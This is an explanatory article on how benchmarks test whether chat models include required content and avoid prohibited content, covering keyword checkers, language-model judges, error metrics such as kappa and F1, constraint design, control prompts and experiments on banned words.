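# Testing whether chat models include required content and avoid prohibited content, with a language model as judge

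## Required content, prohibited content and the model that grades them

A chat model is a language model that answers requests written in ordinary language. Many requests include conditions, and people who build or buy these models test how reliably the answers meet them. Researchers call this instruction-following evaluation. A typical test prompt might read: "Suggest a week of dinners for a family of four. Include a lentil dish. Do not mention nuts." The first sentence sets an open-ended task that thousands of different menus would satisfy. Each of the other two adds a condition that an answer either meets or violates, however good the rest of the menu is.

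Required and prohibited content are both content constraints, meaning demands about what an answer says. "Include a lentil dish" is a positive constraint because something has to be present, and "Do not mention nuts" is a negative constraint because something has to be absent. One line about lentil soup is enough to show that an answer meets the first, but checking the second requires reading the whole answer. A blank reply would satisfy the ban on nuts and fail the request for lentils, so an evaluator scores the two kinds separately. The result is a compliance rate, which is either the share of constraints that the answers satisfy or, more strictly, the share of answers that satisfy every constraint.

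### What counts as content

Other demands would concern how the menu is presented. "Use a table" is about format, "stay under 200 words" is about length, and "sound cheerful" is about style. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, or fixed set of test prompts with a scoring method, makes roughly these distinctions. It defines content constraints as the specific topics or details that a response should address, and separates them from linguistic, style, format and number constraints. Real demands often fit more than one category. *InFoBench* gives a request for a critique of van Gogh's *Starry Night* two labels, content for the painting and format for the critique, and allows up to three labels per demand.

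The word "content" doesn't carry a stable meaning from one benchmark to the next, which matters to anyone comparing scores:

- Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*, count a narrower subject as a content constraint ("5 Chinese films" in place of "5 films"), and also a demand to include or avoid certain keywords.
- Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *MCJudgeBench*, use "Content" for the kind of text, such as a summary or an itinerary. A demand for a lentil dish would fall under their "Component" type, which covers specific pieces of information, and a demand for the word "lentil" under "Lexicon".
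- *EIFBENCH* (2025) lists inclusion and exclusion criteria under content, but also tone and style, although it has a separate style category.
- Zhang, Bei and colleagues (2026), in *FireBench*, a benchmark for business uses, come closest to the distinction between lentils and nuts, with one category for mandatory inclusions and another for mandatory exclusions. Even so, their sample exclusion prompt forbids explanations and sample data (content) along with code fences (format).

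A high score on "negative content requirements" in FireBench is therefore partly a score for formatting.

Some benchmarks leave out constraints on content. For *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) collected constraints from real conversations but dropped those on content, partly because they were harder to extract and partly because the project needed constraints that apply across many tasks. "Answer in at most 100 words" suits almost any question, but "Include a lentil dish" makes no sense for a question about tax. So much of what researchers know about instruction following comes from constraints on form, and it may not transfer to constraints on content.

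### Why a word search is not enough

The easiest way to check an answer is to have a program look for words in it. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify, including "include keywords" and "forbidden words". These checks are fast and repeatable, and they don't rely on a second model that might be wrong.

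String matching can also wrongly flag acceptable answers. DataRobot's *instruction following*, a software vendor's checker, converts the answer and the search term to lower case and tests whether the answer contains the term. If an evaluator forbids "nut", the program fails a menu that includes nutmeg or butternut squash. It also fails any recipe that simmers for twenty minutes, because "minutes" contains "nut".

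Searching for "nut" or "nuts" as whole words fixes all of that but misses almonds and even walnuts. The evaluator can add almonds, walnuts and cashews to the list, but the search would still miss satay sauce, which normally contains peanuts, and marzipan, which is made of almonds. No list is obviously complete. The positive constraint has the same weakness. A search for "lentil" fails a menu with masoor dal, a lentil dish, and passes one that offers chickpea curry "for anyone tired of lentils".

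If a prompt for a menu forbids mentioning nuts, an answer that ends "I left out nuts, as you asked" breaks the constraint. If the prompt said "do not use nuts" instead, the same sentence would be harmless, but a search for the word would wrongly fail the menu. Refining the search would not help, because the two constraints differ in meaning. A family with a nut allergy presumably cares about ingredients, so the evaluator may have written the wrong constraint, but the checker has to apply the one in the prompt.

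Zhou and colleagues met a mild version of the problem even with literal instructions. A model asked to end an email with a set phrase might put the phrase in bold, and the formatting marks then make an exact match fail. They added a looser score, which strips such marks and also tries the answer without its first or last line. This raised the share of instructions counted as followed from 83.6% to 85.4% for GPT-4 and from 55.8% to 59.1% for PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model. They warned that the looser check can wrongly pass an answer, since dropping a line can bring an overlong answer under its word limit.

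A program is still the right tool for checking a demand about literal words ("do not use the word 'nuts'"), but most content demands aren't about literal words. In MCJudgeBench, which draws its constraints from two earlier benchmarks, Lee and colleagues labeled 190 constraints Component and 25 Lexicon. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an article that must not contain any specific examples or anecdotes, and a program can't recognize an anecdote from a list of words. They also point out that a program often can't find the part of the answer a demand applies to, as when each of ten titles has to stay within eight words.

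### From whole answers to lists of criteria

Checking whether an answer meets such demands requires reading it. Human grading is slow and costly, so evaluators now mostly use a judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's answer. The judge receives the request, the answer and a statement of what to look for, and returns a verdict.

In 2023 the judge usually assessed the answer as a whole, either by picking the better of two answers or by giving one answer a score. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two projects from that year, made the method respectable. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that GPT-4's choices matched human preferences more than 80% of the time. It also lists known faults of judges that compare pairs: the order of the two answers affects their choice, and they favour longer answers and text they wrote themselves.

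If a judge and a person agree that menu A is better than menu B, their agreement doesn't show whether either menu includes the required lentils or avoids the prohibited almonds. Jiang and colleagues objected in October 2023 that judging general quality overlooks the individual constraints in an instruction, so they had GPT-4 return a YES or NO verdict for each constraint. They used a model because nearly half of their 820 instructions were open-ended and had no reference answer that a program could compare responses with.

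Qin and colleagues followed in January 2024 with 500 instructions that experts had broken down into 2,250 yes/no questions. They had three specialists grade the same answers twice, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then question by question. The specialists agreed with one another more often on the questions, especially for the harder instructions. The grading rules count a small deviation as a NO, so a plan for seven dinners would fail the ban if one dinner contained an almond.

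Each item in such a list is a criterion, and the whole list is a rubric. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the method spread from instruction following to medical chat and research replication, and into training, where verdicts on single criteria serve as reward signals. In FireBench, Zhang and colleagues divide the grading in the way usual in 2026. They check formats, orderings and rankings with programs, and use a judge, GPT-4.1, only for the 400 prompts with required or prohibited content, each of which has its own rubric.

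### Counting a judge's errors

A judge gives a false pass when it accepts an answer that breaks the constraint, for instance by overlooking the marzipan, and a false fail when it rejects an answer that meets the constraint, such as by objecting to nutmeg. To find either error, evaluators need a gold label, which is a reference decision on each constraint, normally made by people.

Suppose a model writes 100 dinner menus, each with two constraints. The judge then gives 200 verdicts to compare with 200 gold labels. The counts are invented, but the proportion of violations is realistic.

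| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: violated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gold label: satisfied** | 160 | 10 (false fails) | 170 |
| **Gold label: violated** | 12 (false passes) | 18 | 30 |
| **Total** | 172 | 28 | 200 |

The judge's accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the gold label, is 178 out of 200, or 89%. But the judge reported only 18 of the 30 real violations in the menus, so its violation detection rate (also called sensitivity or recall, with violation as the event sought) is 60%. Its precision, the share of reported violations that are real, is 18 out of 28, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, which stays low if either is low, and here it is 0.62. If "satisfied" is the event sought instead, F1 is 0.94 for the same judge on the same menus.

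A judge that passes everything would detect no violations, yet its accuracy would be 85%, only four points below the previous judge's. When most constraints are satisfied, accuracy mainly measures how readily a judge marks them as satisfied.

Actual benchmarks are similarly imbalanced. Of the 653 gold labels in MCJudgeBench, 555 are "yes", 65 are "no" and 33 are "partial", so a judge that always answered "yes" would have an accuracy of 0.850. Lee and colleagues tested eleven configurations of seven models and got accuracies from 0.770 to 0.858, with only three above 0.850. The other eight still have some value, since all eleven beat the always-"yes" judge on macro-F1. Lee and colleagues also report this measure, which is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so the rare labels count as much as the common one. The always-"yes" judge would score about 0.31, while the eleven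 configurations score from 0.44 to 0.64. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning switched on has the highest macro-F1, although its accuracy of 0.828 is below that of the always-"yes" judge.

Wen and colleagues tested 14 general-purpose models as judges of single constraints and reported separate F1 scores for satisfied and violated constraints. F1 ranged from 0.75 to 0.91 for satisfied constraints and from 0.15 to 0.68 for violated ones, so the judges differed mainly in how well they identified violations.

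Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how common violations are. Canaverde and colleagues tested judges on equal numbers of answers written to satisfy a constraint and answers written to break it. One judge, GPT-oss-120B, caught 98.8% of the violations and wrongly failed 11.5% of the good answers, so about nine in ten of its reported violations were real. If the same error rates held where only 15% of constraints are violated, as in the table, that figure would drop to about six in ten, because there would be more good answers to fail by mistake.

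Cohen's kappa deals with the rubber stamp more directly. It takes the observed agreement between two raters, $p_o$, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce given how often each rater uses each label, $p_e$, and divides by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In the table, the judge passes 86% of constraints, and 85% pass under the gold labels. Two raters assigning verdicts at random in those proportions would agree 75% of the time, so the observed 89% agreement gives a kappa of 0.56. A judge that passes every constraint gets 0, and a perfect judge would get 1.

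Kappa is also well below raw agreement when the annotators are people. In the first round of labelling for IF-RewardBench, two annotators agreed on 92% of judgements, with a kappa of 0.67. Those figures imply a chance agreement of about 76%. A later round of checking, against the final labels, reached 95% agreement and a kappa of 0.87. Three more points of agreement would not normally raise kappa that much, but the later figures imply a lower chance agreement, about 62%. That fits a set with a larger share of violations (in the finished benchmark, annotators marked 74.6% of constraints as followed). Kappa corrects for lopsided labels within one set of answers, but kappas from sets with different shares of violations still aren't directly comparable.

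## Writing constraints into open-ended prompts

A compliance rate depends on the constraints as well as the model. Almost any model will include a vegetable in a week of dinners, and no model can include lentils every night and also leave them out on Friday. Evaluators learn little about instruction following from either constraint, so they have to consider where their constraints come from and which to discard.

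IFEval introduced a reusable list of instructions. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts an average of about 1.5 instructions per IFEval prompt. FollowBench introduced graded difficulty by adding constraints to a request step by step, so an evaluator can see where a model starts to fail. It has five levels, according to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026). InFoBench introduced criteria written separately for each request. Later benchmarks mostly recombine the ideas of these three early ones, and differ in who or what supplies the constraints.

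### Where the constraints come from

The most direct method is to have people write both the prompts and the rubrics. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues at Meta, 2025) collected 1,645 dialogues this way. The same annotator wrote each prompt and its rubric of up to 20 criteria, which makes the rubric less likely to require something the prompt doesn't. Other people then reviewed the rubric.

AdvancedIF's annotators kept only prompts on which a model had failed. This makes the test hard, but the scores don't measure how often models fail on ordinary requests, and the filter probably lowers the scores of models that fail in similar ways to the one used for filtering. The benchmark has a category for negative constraints, where the user tells the model to leave out specific details, but none for required content.

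Surge AI, the data vendor that worked on AdvancedIF, now thinks models have largely mastered that benchmark's simple, independent constraints. Its own ComplexConstraints has 75 prompts with 1,559 criteria, about 21 per prompt, based on the daily work of people such as restaurant managers and film producers. In one prompt, four members of a film crew have tested positive for COVID, and the model has to write a memo to the crew that doesn't name them, a contact-tracing list, a new shooting schedule and a letter to the bond company. Surge AI reports that top models score under 40%. The company sells this kind of data, so it has an interest in showing that models still need it, and 75 prompts is a small sample for distinguishing models with similar scores.

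Prompts written by experts still reflect what experts imagine people ask for. Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built *WILDIFEVAL* from real conversations on the Chatbot Arena website. They took the first message of each conversation and removed requests that were toxic, about code or not in English. Llama 3.1 405B then judged whether each remaining request contained constraints, and they kept the 10% for which it answered "yes" most confidently. GPT-4o split each of those requests into a task and separate constraints. After some trimming, 7,523 requests remained, with 24,731 distinct constraints and an average of 3.25 per request.

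The most common types were "Include / Avoid" and "Focus / Emphasis", so these users constrained content more than form. The filter may have exaggerated this, because its prompt gave "avoid mentioning" as an example of what to look for. The "Include / Avoid" label also doesn't separate prohibitions from requirements, but the opening verbs allow a rough estimate. Among the 65% of constraints that open with a verb, 19% open with "Do", which presumably means "Do not" in most cases. Constraints that open with "Do" are therefore about one in eight of the total, although some of them surely concern format.

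Splitting a request into constraints can also change its meaning. The instructions to GPT-4o include a worked example in which a user says it would be cool if a rap had a catchy chorus. The sample answer rewrites this as "The song may have a very catchy chorus", which no song could violate.

Lior and colleagues call their approach top-down because it starts from whole requests. MOSAIC, a benchmark that Purpura and colleagues built at the bank Capital One, works bottom-up, with a program assembling each prompt from one of four writing tasks (such as a marketing email), one of eight products and one to 20 constraints from a pool of 21. This produced 765,472 prompts, from which they sampled 4,000 so that each constraint appears about equally often at each list length. Because constraints appear in different combinations and positions, an evaluator can estimate how hard each one is to follow,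 separately from those effects. The drawback is that every constraint has to suit products as different as a savings account and a smartphone. Most of the 21 therefore concern form or general quality, and the clearest content constraints are to use or avoid given keywords.

### How copied text makes constraints easy

Evaluators can also derive constraints from a finished text. In a method called back-translation, a language model reads an article and writes the instructions that its author might have received. The method is inexpensive, and if the instructions describe the article accurately, the article shows that one text can satisfy them all.

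The weakness of this approach is that the constraints may reveal the original article, as *UNSPECIFIC* (Sharma, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) shows. In the paper's news experiment, GPT-4.1 Mini wrote 39 constraints for each of 25 prompts. For a local news story about student walkouts in Alaska, one constraint was "Identify the Alaska Association of Student Government as the organizer of the protest." GPT-4.1 Mini named the association even though its instructions were to avoid proper nouns. The model under test can satisfy this constraint by repeating it, and with 39 like it, the model could often rebuild the original article by reordering them and adding transitions. Asking GPT-4.1 Mini for more general constraints didn't make the test harder. GPT-5 Mini satisfied 90.4% of those, compared with 89.7% of the ordinary ones.

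Sharma and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Two articles.** The constraint writer reads a second, similar article and lists only constraints that both articles satisfy. The Alaskan association then disappears, and the constraint asks about the involvement of "student government or community groups".
- **Replacing the easy ones.** GPT-4.1 Mini writes an article from the main task alone, without seeing any constraints. If this article happens to satisfy a constraint, the model replaces that constraint with a harder one.
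- **Scoring a summary.** GPT-4.1 Mini cuts the finished answer to a quarter of its length, and the judge grades the summary as well. A constraint that the answer met in one stray sentence tends to drop out.

The table gives the share of constraints satisfied in the news experiment, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge.

| Constraints | GPT-5 Mini, full article | GPT-5 Mini, summary | Llama 3 8B, full article |
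|---|---|---|---|
| From one article | 89.7% | 48.4% | 50.7% |
| From two articles | 95.1% | 65.7% | 57.9% |
| From one article, easy ones replaced | 77.5% | 35.5% | 38.2% |
| From two articles, easy ones replaced | 78.2% | 46.5% | 38.1% |

The main result is that GPT-5 Mini's rate fell from 90% to 78%. Replacing the easy constraints accounts for the whole fall, with either one article or two. The second article didn't cause it, since adding that article alone raised the rate to 95%.

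With the second article, more of the constraints also survive the summary (46.5% against 35.5%), and they read more like something a person would ask for. Two annotators compared synthetic constraints with human-written ones. They preferred the human ones by 59% to 36% when the synthetic ones came from a single article, but preferred the synthetic ones by 48% to 41% after both changes. I wouldn't rely much on this comparison, because the annotators agreed on only 60% of their judgements (kappa 0.31).

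The summary score suits themes better than details. A summary of a week's dinners could easily omit Thursday's lentil soup, even if the full plan included it as the family asked. For a prohibition, the score is misleading because the summary could omit the almonds that broke the rule. The score also depends on length. In a later run, GPT-5 Mini satisfied 78.8% of the revised single-article news constraints in a full article and 29.3% in its summary. When Sharma and colleagues asked for an article of the summary's length from the start, it satisfied 37.1%, so most of the drop came from lack of room.

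Back-translation is also a poor source of negative constraints. An article shows what its author included, but not which of its many omissions would make useful prohibitions. The Alaskan story satisfies "Do not mention submarines", for example, but that constraint is a poor test because a model would be unlikely to mention submarines anyway.

### Screening the constraints

An evaluator has to check that each constraint, whatever its source, is possible to satisfy, isn't trivial, has a meaning readers agree on, and doesn't conflict with the others.

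The best way to show that a list of constraints can be satisfied is to provide an answer that satisfies it. Back-translation starts with such an answer, but it no longer serves as proof once the easy constraints are replaced. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a few of the revised constraints may contradict each other. *CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese benchmark of 1,000 prompts, includes an ideal answer prepared by annotators for each prompt. Three inspectors reviewed a sample of 100 and rated 94% of the prompts, 94% of the ideal answers and 93% of the checklists as high quality. This is a good result for such laborious work, but flaws in 7% of checklists still matter when the best models fail only a few per cent of constraints.

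Readers are most likely to disagree about constraints that the prompt leaves unstated. Surge AI includes these deliberately. If some of a restaurant's staff observe religious dietary restrictions, its rubric requires the schedule to keep them away from pork preparation, whether or not the manager spells this out. A sensible manager would probably agree, but other implied constraints will be less obvious, and a model that misses one has failed to infer a wish rather than ignored an instruction. A quick check is to have two people grade the same dozen answers before the constraint enters the test, and to reword the constraint if they disagree.

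Conflicts are easy to create by accident, especially with templates. Two of MOSAIC's 21 constraints ask for a body of two or three paragraphs and a body organized into lists. A prompt with 20 of the constraints leaves out only one, so about nine in ten such prompts should contain both. Requiring some keywords while forbidding others also causes problems. For Llama 3.3 70B, compliance with these two constraints had a correlation of −0.44.

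*ConInstruct*, a benchmark by He, Zhang and colleagues, shows how conflicting constraints affect scores. GPT-4o added constraints to 100 short requests, then wrote new constraints that contradicted the existing ones. In one case, an email had to open with "I hope this message finds you well", but the new constraint banned the word "message" from the opening sentence. Annotators revised any conflict that was open to dispute. For example, a limit of 150–200 words doesn't clearly conflict with a demand to be "brief", because "brief" has no definite length.

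Models usually answered requests with conflicting constraints without mentioning the conflict. Given one or two conflicts, GPT-4o said nothing about them in 97.5% of cases, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which raised them most often, did so in only 45%. On three types of conflict, GPT-4o satisfied 87% of the original constraints before a contradictory one was added. With the contradictory constraint added at the end, it satisfied the original in 44% of cases and the new one in 43%. An unnoticed conflict can therefore halve a model's measured compliance even when the model does as well as possible. Order also mattered. When the new constraint came before the original, GPT-4o satisfied the original in 65% of cases and the new one in 24%.

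A model can help find conflicts before the test runs. When He and colleagues asked models directly whether a prompt contained a conflict, DeepSeek-R1 reached an average F1 of 91.5% and GPT-4o 84.9%. About half of their prompts had a conflict, though, and precision would be lower where conflicts are rare. In a related experiment, GPT-4o was told to ask for clarification if it saw a conflict, and it did so for 96% of the conflicting prompts but also for 40% of the conflict-free ones, so a person should check whatever the model flags. Canaverde and colleagues also control for conflicts when they add constraints during a conversation.

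### Compliance without the instruction

The remaining check, whether a constraint is trivial, requires an experiment. The evaluator sends the same prompt without the constraint (the control prompt) and measures the share of answers that satisfy the constraint anyway (the unprompted compliance).

Suppose 92% of dinner menus omit nuts when the prompt doesn't mention them, and 99% do when it forbids them. Suppose 15% include a lentil dish unprompted, and 99% do on request. Both constraints have a compliance rate of 99%, but requesting lentils raised the rate by 84 percentage points, while forbidding nuts raised it by only seven.

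Seven points is not a poor result for the ban, however, because only eight were available. Violations fell from 8% to 1%, so the instruction removed seven eighths of them. If $c_0$ is the unprompted compliance and $c_1$ is the compliance with the instruction, the share of violations removed is

$$\frac{c_1 - c_0}{1 - c_0}$$

This gives 0.07/0.08, or 87.5%, for nuts and 0.84/0.85, or 98.8%, for lentils. The formula matches that of Cohen's kappa, with unprompted compliance in place of chance agreement. An evaluator should also report the plain gain, which shows how much the instruction changed compliance across all answers, because the share removed only shows how well it worked on answers that would otherwise have broken the constraint.

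The control matters most for prohibitions, because most answers would leave out any particular thing anyway. A model that ignored every constraint would still score 92% on avoiding nuts, but only 15% on including lentils. Averaging the two kinds of constraint without a control would make models look better at obeying prohibitions than they are.

The small number of violations also makes the result for a ban unreliable. In the nut example, eight of the 100 answers without the ban contained nuts, compared with one of the 100 answers with it. One more violation with the ban would lower the share removed from 87.5% to 75%. The evaluator can collect more answers or choose a request that is more likely to produce the forbidden content. Asking for snacks for a long hike, for example, would probably produce far more answers with nuts than asking for family dinners.

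The articles that Sharma and colleagues generated without constraints work as a control of this kind. They satisfied 53% of the constraints drawn from two articles for news, 54% for blogs and 61% for stories. For constraints drawn from a single article, the figures were 23%, 19% and 30%. More general constraints are more natural, but a model is also more likely to meet them by accident.

Their control has two limits as a measure of unprompted compliance. First, it uses one article per prompt, so a constraint that half of all unprompted articles would satisfy has a 50% chance of passing as non-trivial. Second, GPT-4.1 Mini wrote the articles, but the test covers other models, which write differently. Measuring an instruction's effect on a given model requires several control answers from that model, graded by the same judge as the answers written with the instruction. Such a control can also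 show that a ban backfires, with the model violating it more often when given the instruction than without it.

### Scope and placement

A negative constraint should make clear whether it covers a word, a topic or anything the answer implies. "Do not use the word 'camera'" covers only the word. A sentence about taking sharper photos at night could satisfy it but would arguably break "Do not discuss the camera", which covers the topic. A ban on implications is broader still, as in Surge AI's example of a financial disclosure that must not reveal anything the company hasn't publicly filed. The judge can't check this from the answer alone and also needs the company's public filings.

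A ban may also apply to only part of the answer. In the film-crew prompt, the sick people's names must stay out of the memo, but the contact-tracing list may well need them. A criterion that says only "does not name the sick crew members" would fail a correct answer that includes them in the list. For the dinner menu, a careful evaluator might write, "No dish may contain peanuts or tree nuts, including in sauces and garnishes. The answer may say that the menu is nut-free." This is clumsier than "no nuts", but it settles most of the cases on which two readers would disagree.

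A developer can put a constraint in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation, or a user can put it in a message. MOSAIC puts all its constraints in the system prompt and the product description in the user's message, while WildIFEval's constraints come from users' opening messages.

AdvancedIF covers both placements, and models do worse when the constraints are in the system prompt. With reasoning on, GPT-5 satisfied every criterion in 86.9% of single-turn dialogues but in only 72.8% of those that test the system prompt. Placement doesn't explain the whole gap, because the system-prompt dialogues are also longer, at 11 turns on average, and have more criteria, 9.8 each against 7.4, and one failed criterion fails the dialogue. If criteria succeeded or failed independently at the single-turn rate, the extra criteria alone would lower the score to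 about 83%. The other ten points could come from placement, the longer conversations or harder constraints. Separating these causes would require testing the same constraint on the same task in both placements.

A constraint's position in the list also affects how often models follow it. Purpura and colleagues found that Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models complied more with constraints near the start of the list, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude models complied more with later ones. An evaluator who always puts the prohibitions last can't separate the effect of prohibition from the effect of position. Shuffling the list avoids this problem.

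### Requiring and prohibiting the same thing

Comparing "include lentils" with "do not mention nuts" changes both the food and whether it is required or prohibited, so the two effects cannot be separated. A cleaner design requires each element, such as lentils, in some prompts and prohibits it in others. One set of control answers, generated without either constraint, then provides the baseline for both versions. If 15% of the control menus contain lentils, baseline compliance is 15% for the requirement and 85% for the prohibition.

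MOSAIC has a list of keywords for each product, such as "camera", "display" and "battery life" for the smartphone. A program adds constraints to the prompt that require or forbid words from the list, and code checks whether the response follows them.

| Model | Complied when keywords were required | Complied when keywords were forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.4% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.4% | 80.9% |
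| Qwen3 8B | 97.6% | 90.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 93.7% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 88.3% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.4% | 99.6% |

Four of the seven models did worse with prohibitions and three did better, so these results don't support a general rule that prohibitions are harder. The scoring is also lenient. Purpura and colleagues count a keyword constraint as followed if the answer gets at least half of the words right, so an email that uses one of two forbidden words still passes.

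Even without the constraints, the model would probably meet the requirements here more often than the prohibitions. The smartphone's description, included in every request, already mentions the display, the camera and the battery life, and a marketing email would naturally repeat them. With nuts and family dinners, the model would probably meet the prohibition more often. To find out whether a model handles prohibitions worse than requirements, an evaluator therefore needs both the paired versions and the control prompt.

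## How prohibitions change what models write

When a prompt bans a specific word, a short program can check whether the answer contains it, so a judge's errors don't affect the result. Experiments have measured how often models use a banned word anyway and how leaving it out affects the rest of the answer.

### When the forbidden word is the obvious answer

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 2,500 prompts, each of which forbade the word that best completed it. A prompt of this kind might ask for the capital of France in one word without using "Paris". The prompts included facts, everyday knowledge, idioms with the last word missing ("spill the ___") and some deliberately surreal sentences. Rana sampled 16 answers per prompt, 40,000 in all, and used a program to search them for the forbidden word.

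The experiment's main measure is semantic pressure, $P_0$, the probability that the answer begins with the word when nothing forbids it. Rana adds up the probabilities of the word's variants, such as "Paris" and "PARIS", but excludes longer words that begin with it, such as "Parisian". For one-word answers, $P_0$ is roughly one minus the unprompted compliance.

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban |
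|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

Rana fitted a logistic curve to the 40,000 answers, where $p$ is the probability of a violation:

$$p = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

At $P_0 = 0.1$ the expression in brackets is −2.67, which gives a violation rate of about 6%. At $P_0 = 0.9$ it is −0.47, which gives about 39%. The curve describes averages well, but prompts with the same pressure vary a lot, so it doesn't predict well whether a model will obey a particular ban.

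Bans on obvious words fail more often, but on the fitted curve they also prevent a larger share of violations. At high pressure, the ban cuts violations from about 90% to 39%, a 57% reduction. At $P_0 = 0.1$, it cuts them from 10% to 6%, a reduction of only about a third.

To compare failures with successes, Rana also counted a prompt as a failure if the model's top-choice answer contained the forbidden word, which happened for 624 of the 2,500 prompts. Among prompts with a pressure of 0.8 or more, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes but only 0.19 in failures. Some of this gap follows from the definition, since a word whose probability has fallen close to zero can't be the top answer. But without the ban, the two groups had almost the same probability of producing the word, so the difference came from how the model responded to the instruction.

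Rana traced that difference to the last few of the model's 28 layers, the successive stages of computation that lead to each word. In one test, Rana ran a prompt with the ban but replaced the internal state at a late layer with the state from a run without the ban. When the model had obeyed the ban, this raised the banned word's probability by up to 0.38, so the late layers had been suppressing the word. When the model had used the word anyway, replacing the state lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so the ban had been making the word more likely.

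### Whether naming the word backfires

A ban has to name what it forbids, and naming a word could make the model more likely to write it. People often compare this with the "white bear" effect in psychology, where trying not to think of something brings it to mind.

Rana found that banning a word made it more likely to appear in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. This happened on about 410 prompts, and the model still avoided the word on roughly 240 of them. In another 40% of failures, the ban clearly lowered the word's probability, but not by enough to keep the model from using it.

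It was most common at low pressure. The ban raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average in the 62 low-pressure failures and lowered it by 0.02 in the 942 successes. These effects roughly cancel, so the ban barely changed the word's average probability on low-pressure prompts. The test design may be partly responsible, because every forbidden word was also the best answer to its question. When the model didn't know the answer, the ban revealed it, whereas an instruction like "Do not mention nuts" doesn't tell a model what to cook.

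Including the successes also ruled out the explanation that the model fails because it gives more attention (a measure of which earlier words feed into the next one) to the forbidden word than to "Do not". It did this in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. The first version of the paper didn't report how often its signs of failure appeared in successes.

Some studies make stronger claims that prohibitions backfire, but their comparisons are weaker. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models the instruction "do not mention X", followed by up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) of other text. They report that X was generally more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest stretches of text. But any recently mentioned word might become less likely as more text follows, so this doesn't show that the prohibition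 caused the effect. Several of the models, including GPT-2 Small, also had not been trained to follow instructions. GPT-OSS-20B, the newest model and one of the largest, showed little or no sign of backfiring.

A better test compares a forbidden word with one that the prompt simply mentions. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison by measuring how easily a concept can be recovered from the model's internal state. Concepts were easiest to recover after a plain mention, somewhat harder after an instruction to suppress them, and much harder when the prompt didn't mention them. The instruction therefore removes only part of the effect that naming a concept has on the internal state, and this measurement doesn't show whether the remaining effect changes the answer.

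### Longer answers and newer models

One-word answers are an unusually harsh test. If the correct answer is "Paris" and that word is forbidden, Qwen must either break the ban or answer incorrectly. A dinner menu rarely forces that choice, but it has many more places where a forbidden word could appear, so violation rates for longer answers could be higher or lower than Rana's.

The party game Taboo is closer to ordinary writing. A player describes a word for others to guess, but can't use the related words listed on the card, which are the ones most people would think of first. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave models 194 Italian cards and limited each description to 30 words. A program checked the descriptions for the forbidden words and others from the same root.

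Without the ban, 34% of the descriptions by Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, avoided all the forbidden words. With the ban, 91% did, so the instruction removed about 87% of the violations. Gemma did better than Rana's Qwen model despite being smaller, and the forbidden words were natural ones in both experiments. The most likely reason is that 30 words leave room to rephrase.

Reasoning before answering also helped. With the ban in the prompt, gpt-oss-20b complied in 72% of descriptions without reasoning and 97% with it. The remaining violations with reasoning were all related forms of a forbidden word rather than the word itself.

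Candussio and colleagues also tried a method that never names the forbidden words to Gemma. It identifies internal features linked to those words and steers the model away from them as it writes. Only 56% of the descriptions written this way complied, compared with 91% when the prompt listed the words. Steering is cruder than a clear instruction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of naming the words, but it suggests that the benefit of telling a model what to avoid can outweigh the priming caused by naming it.

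Newer models often do well on simple bans, as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with MOSAIC's forbidden keywords. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), models also broke prohibitions less often than any other type of constraint, with a failure rate of 2.5%, although a judge decided what counted as a failure. These results don't show how a current frontier model would do on Rana's high-pressure prompts.

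### Rephrasing a ban as a positive instruction

If naming the prohibited word is a risk, the prompt could tell the model what to do instead. Rana suggests replacing "Do not say Paris" with "Use only general geographic terms", but didn't test this or any other rewording.

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related question in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. They took requirements that code can check and worded each one in several ways. For example, they reworded "Answer using exactly eight words" as "Do not use more or fewer than eight words" and "Avoid using any number of words other than eight". The same answers satisfy all three versions. The tests covered 100 short tasks. The word-count results pool eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and the other rows pool six models each.

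| Requirement | Positive wording | "Do not" | "Avoid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact number of words | 49.5% | 39.0% | 28.9% |
| A keyword exactly once | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
| Between 8 and 12 words | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| Valid JSON (a data format) and nothing else | 13.1% | 16.1% | 20.6% |

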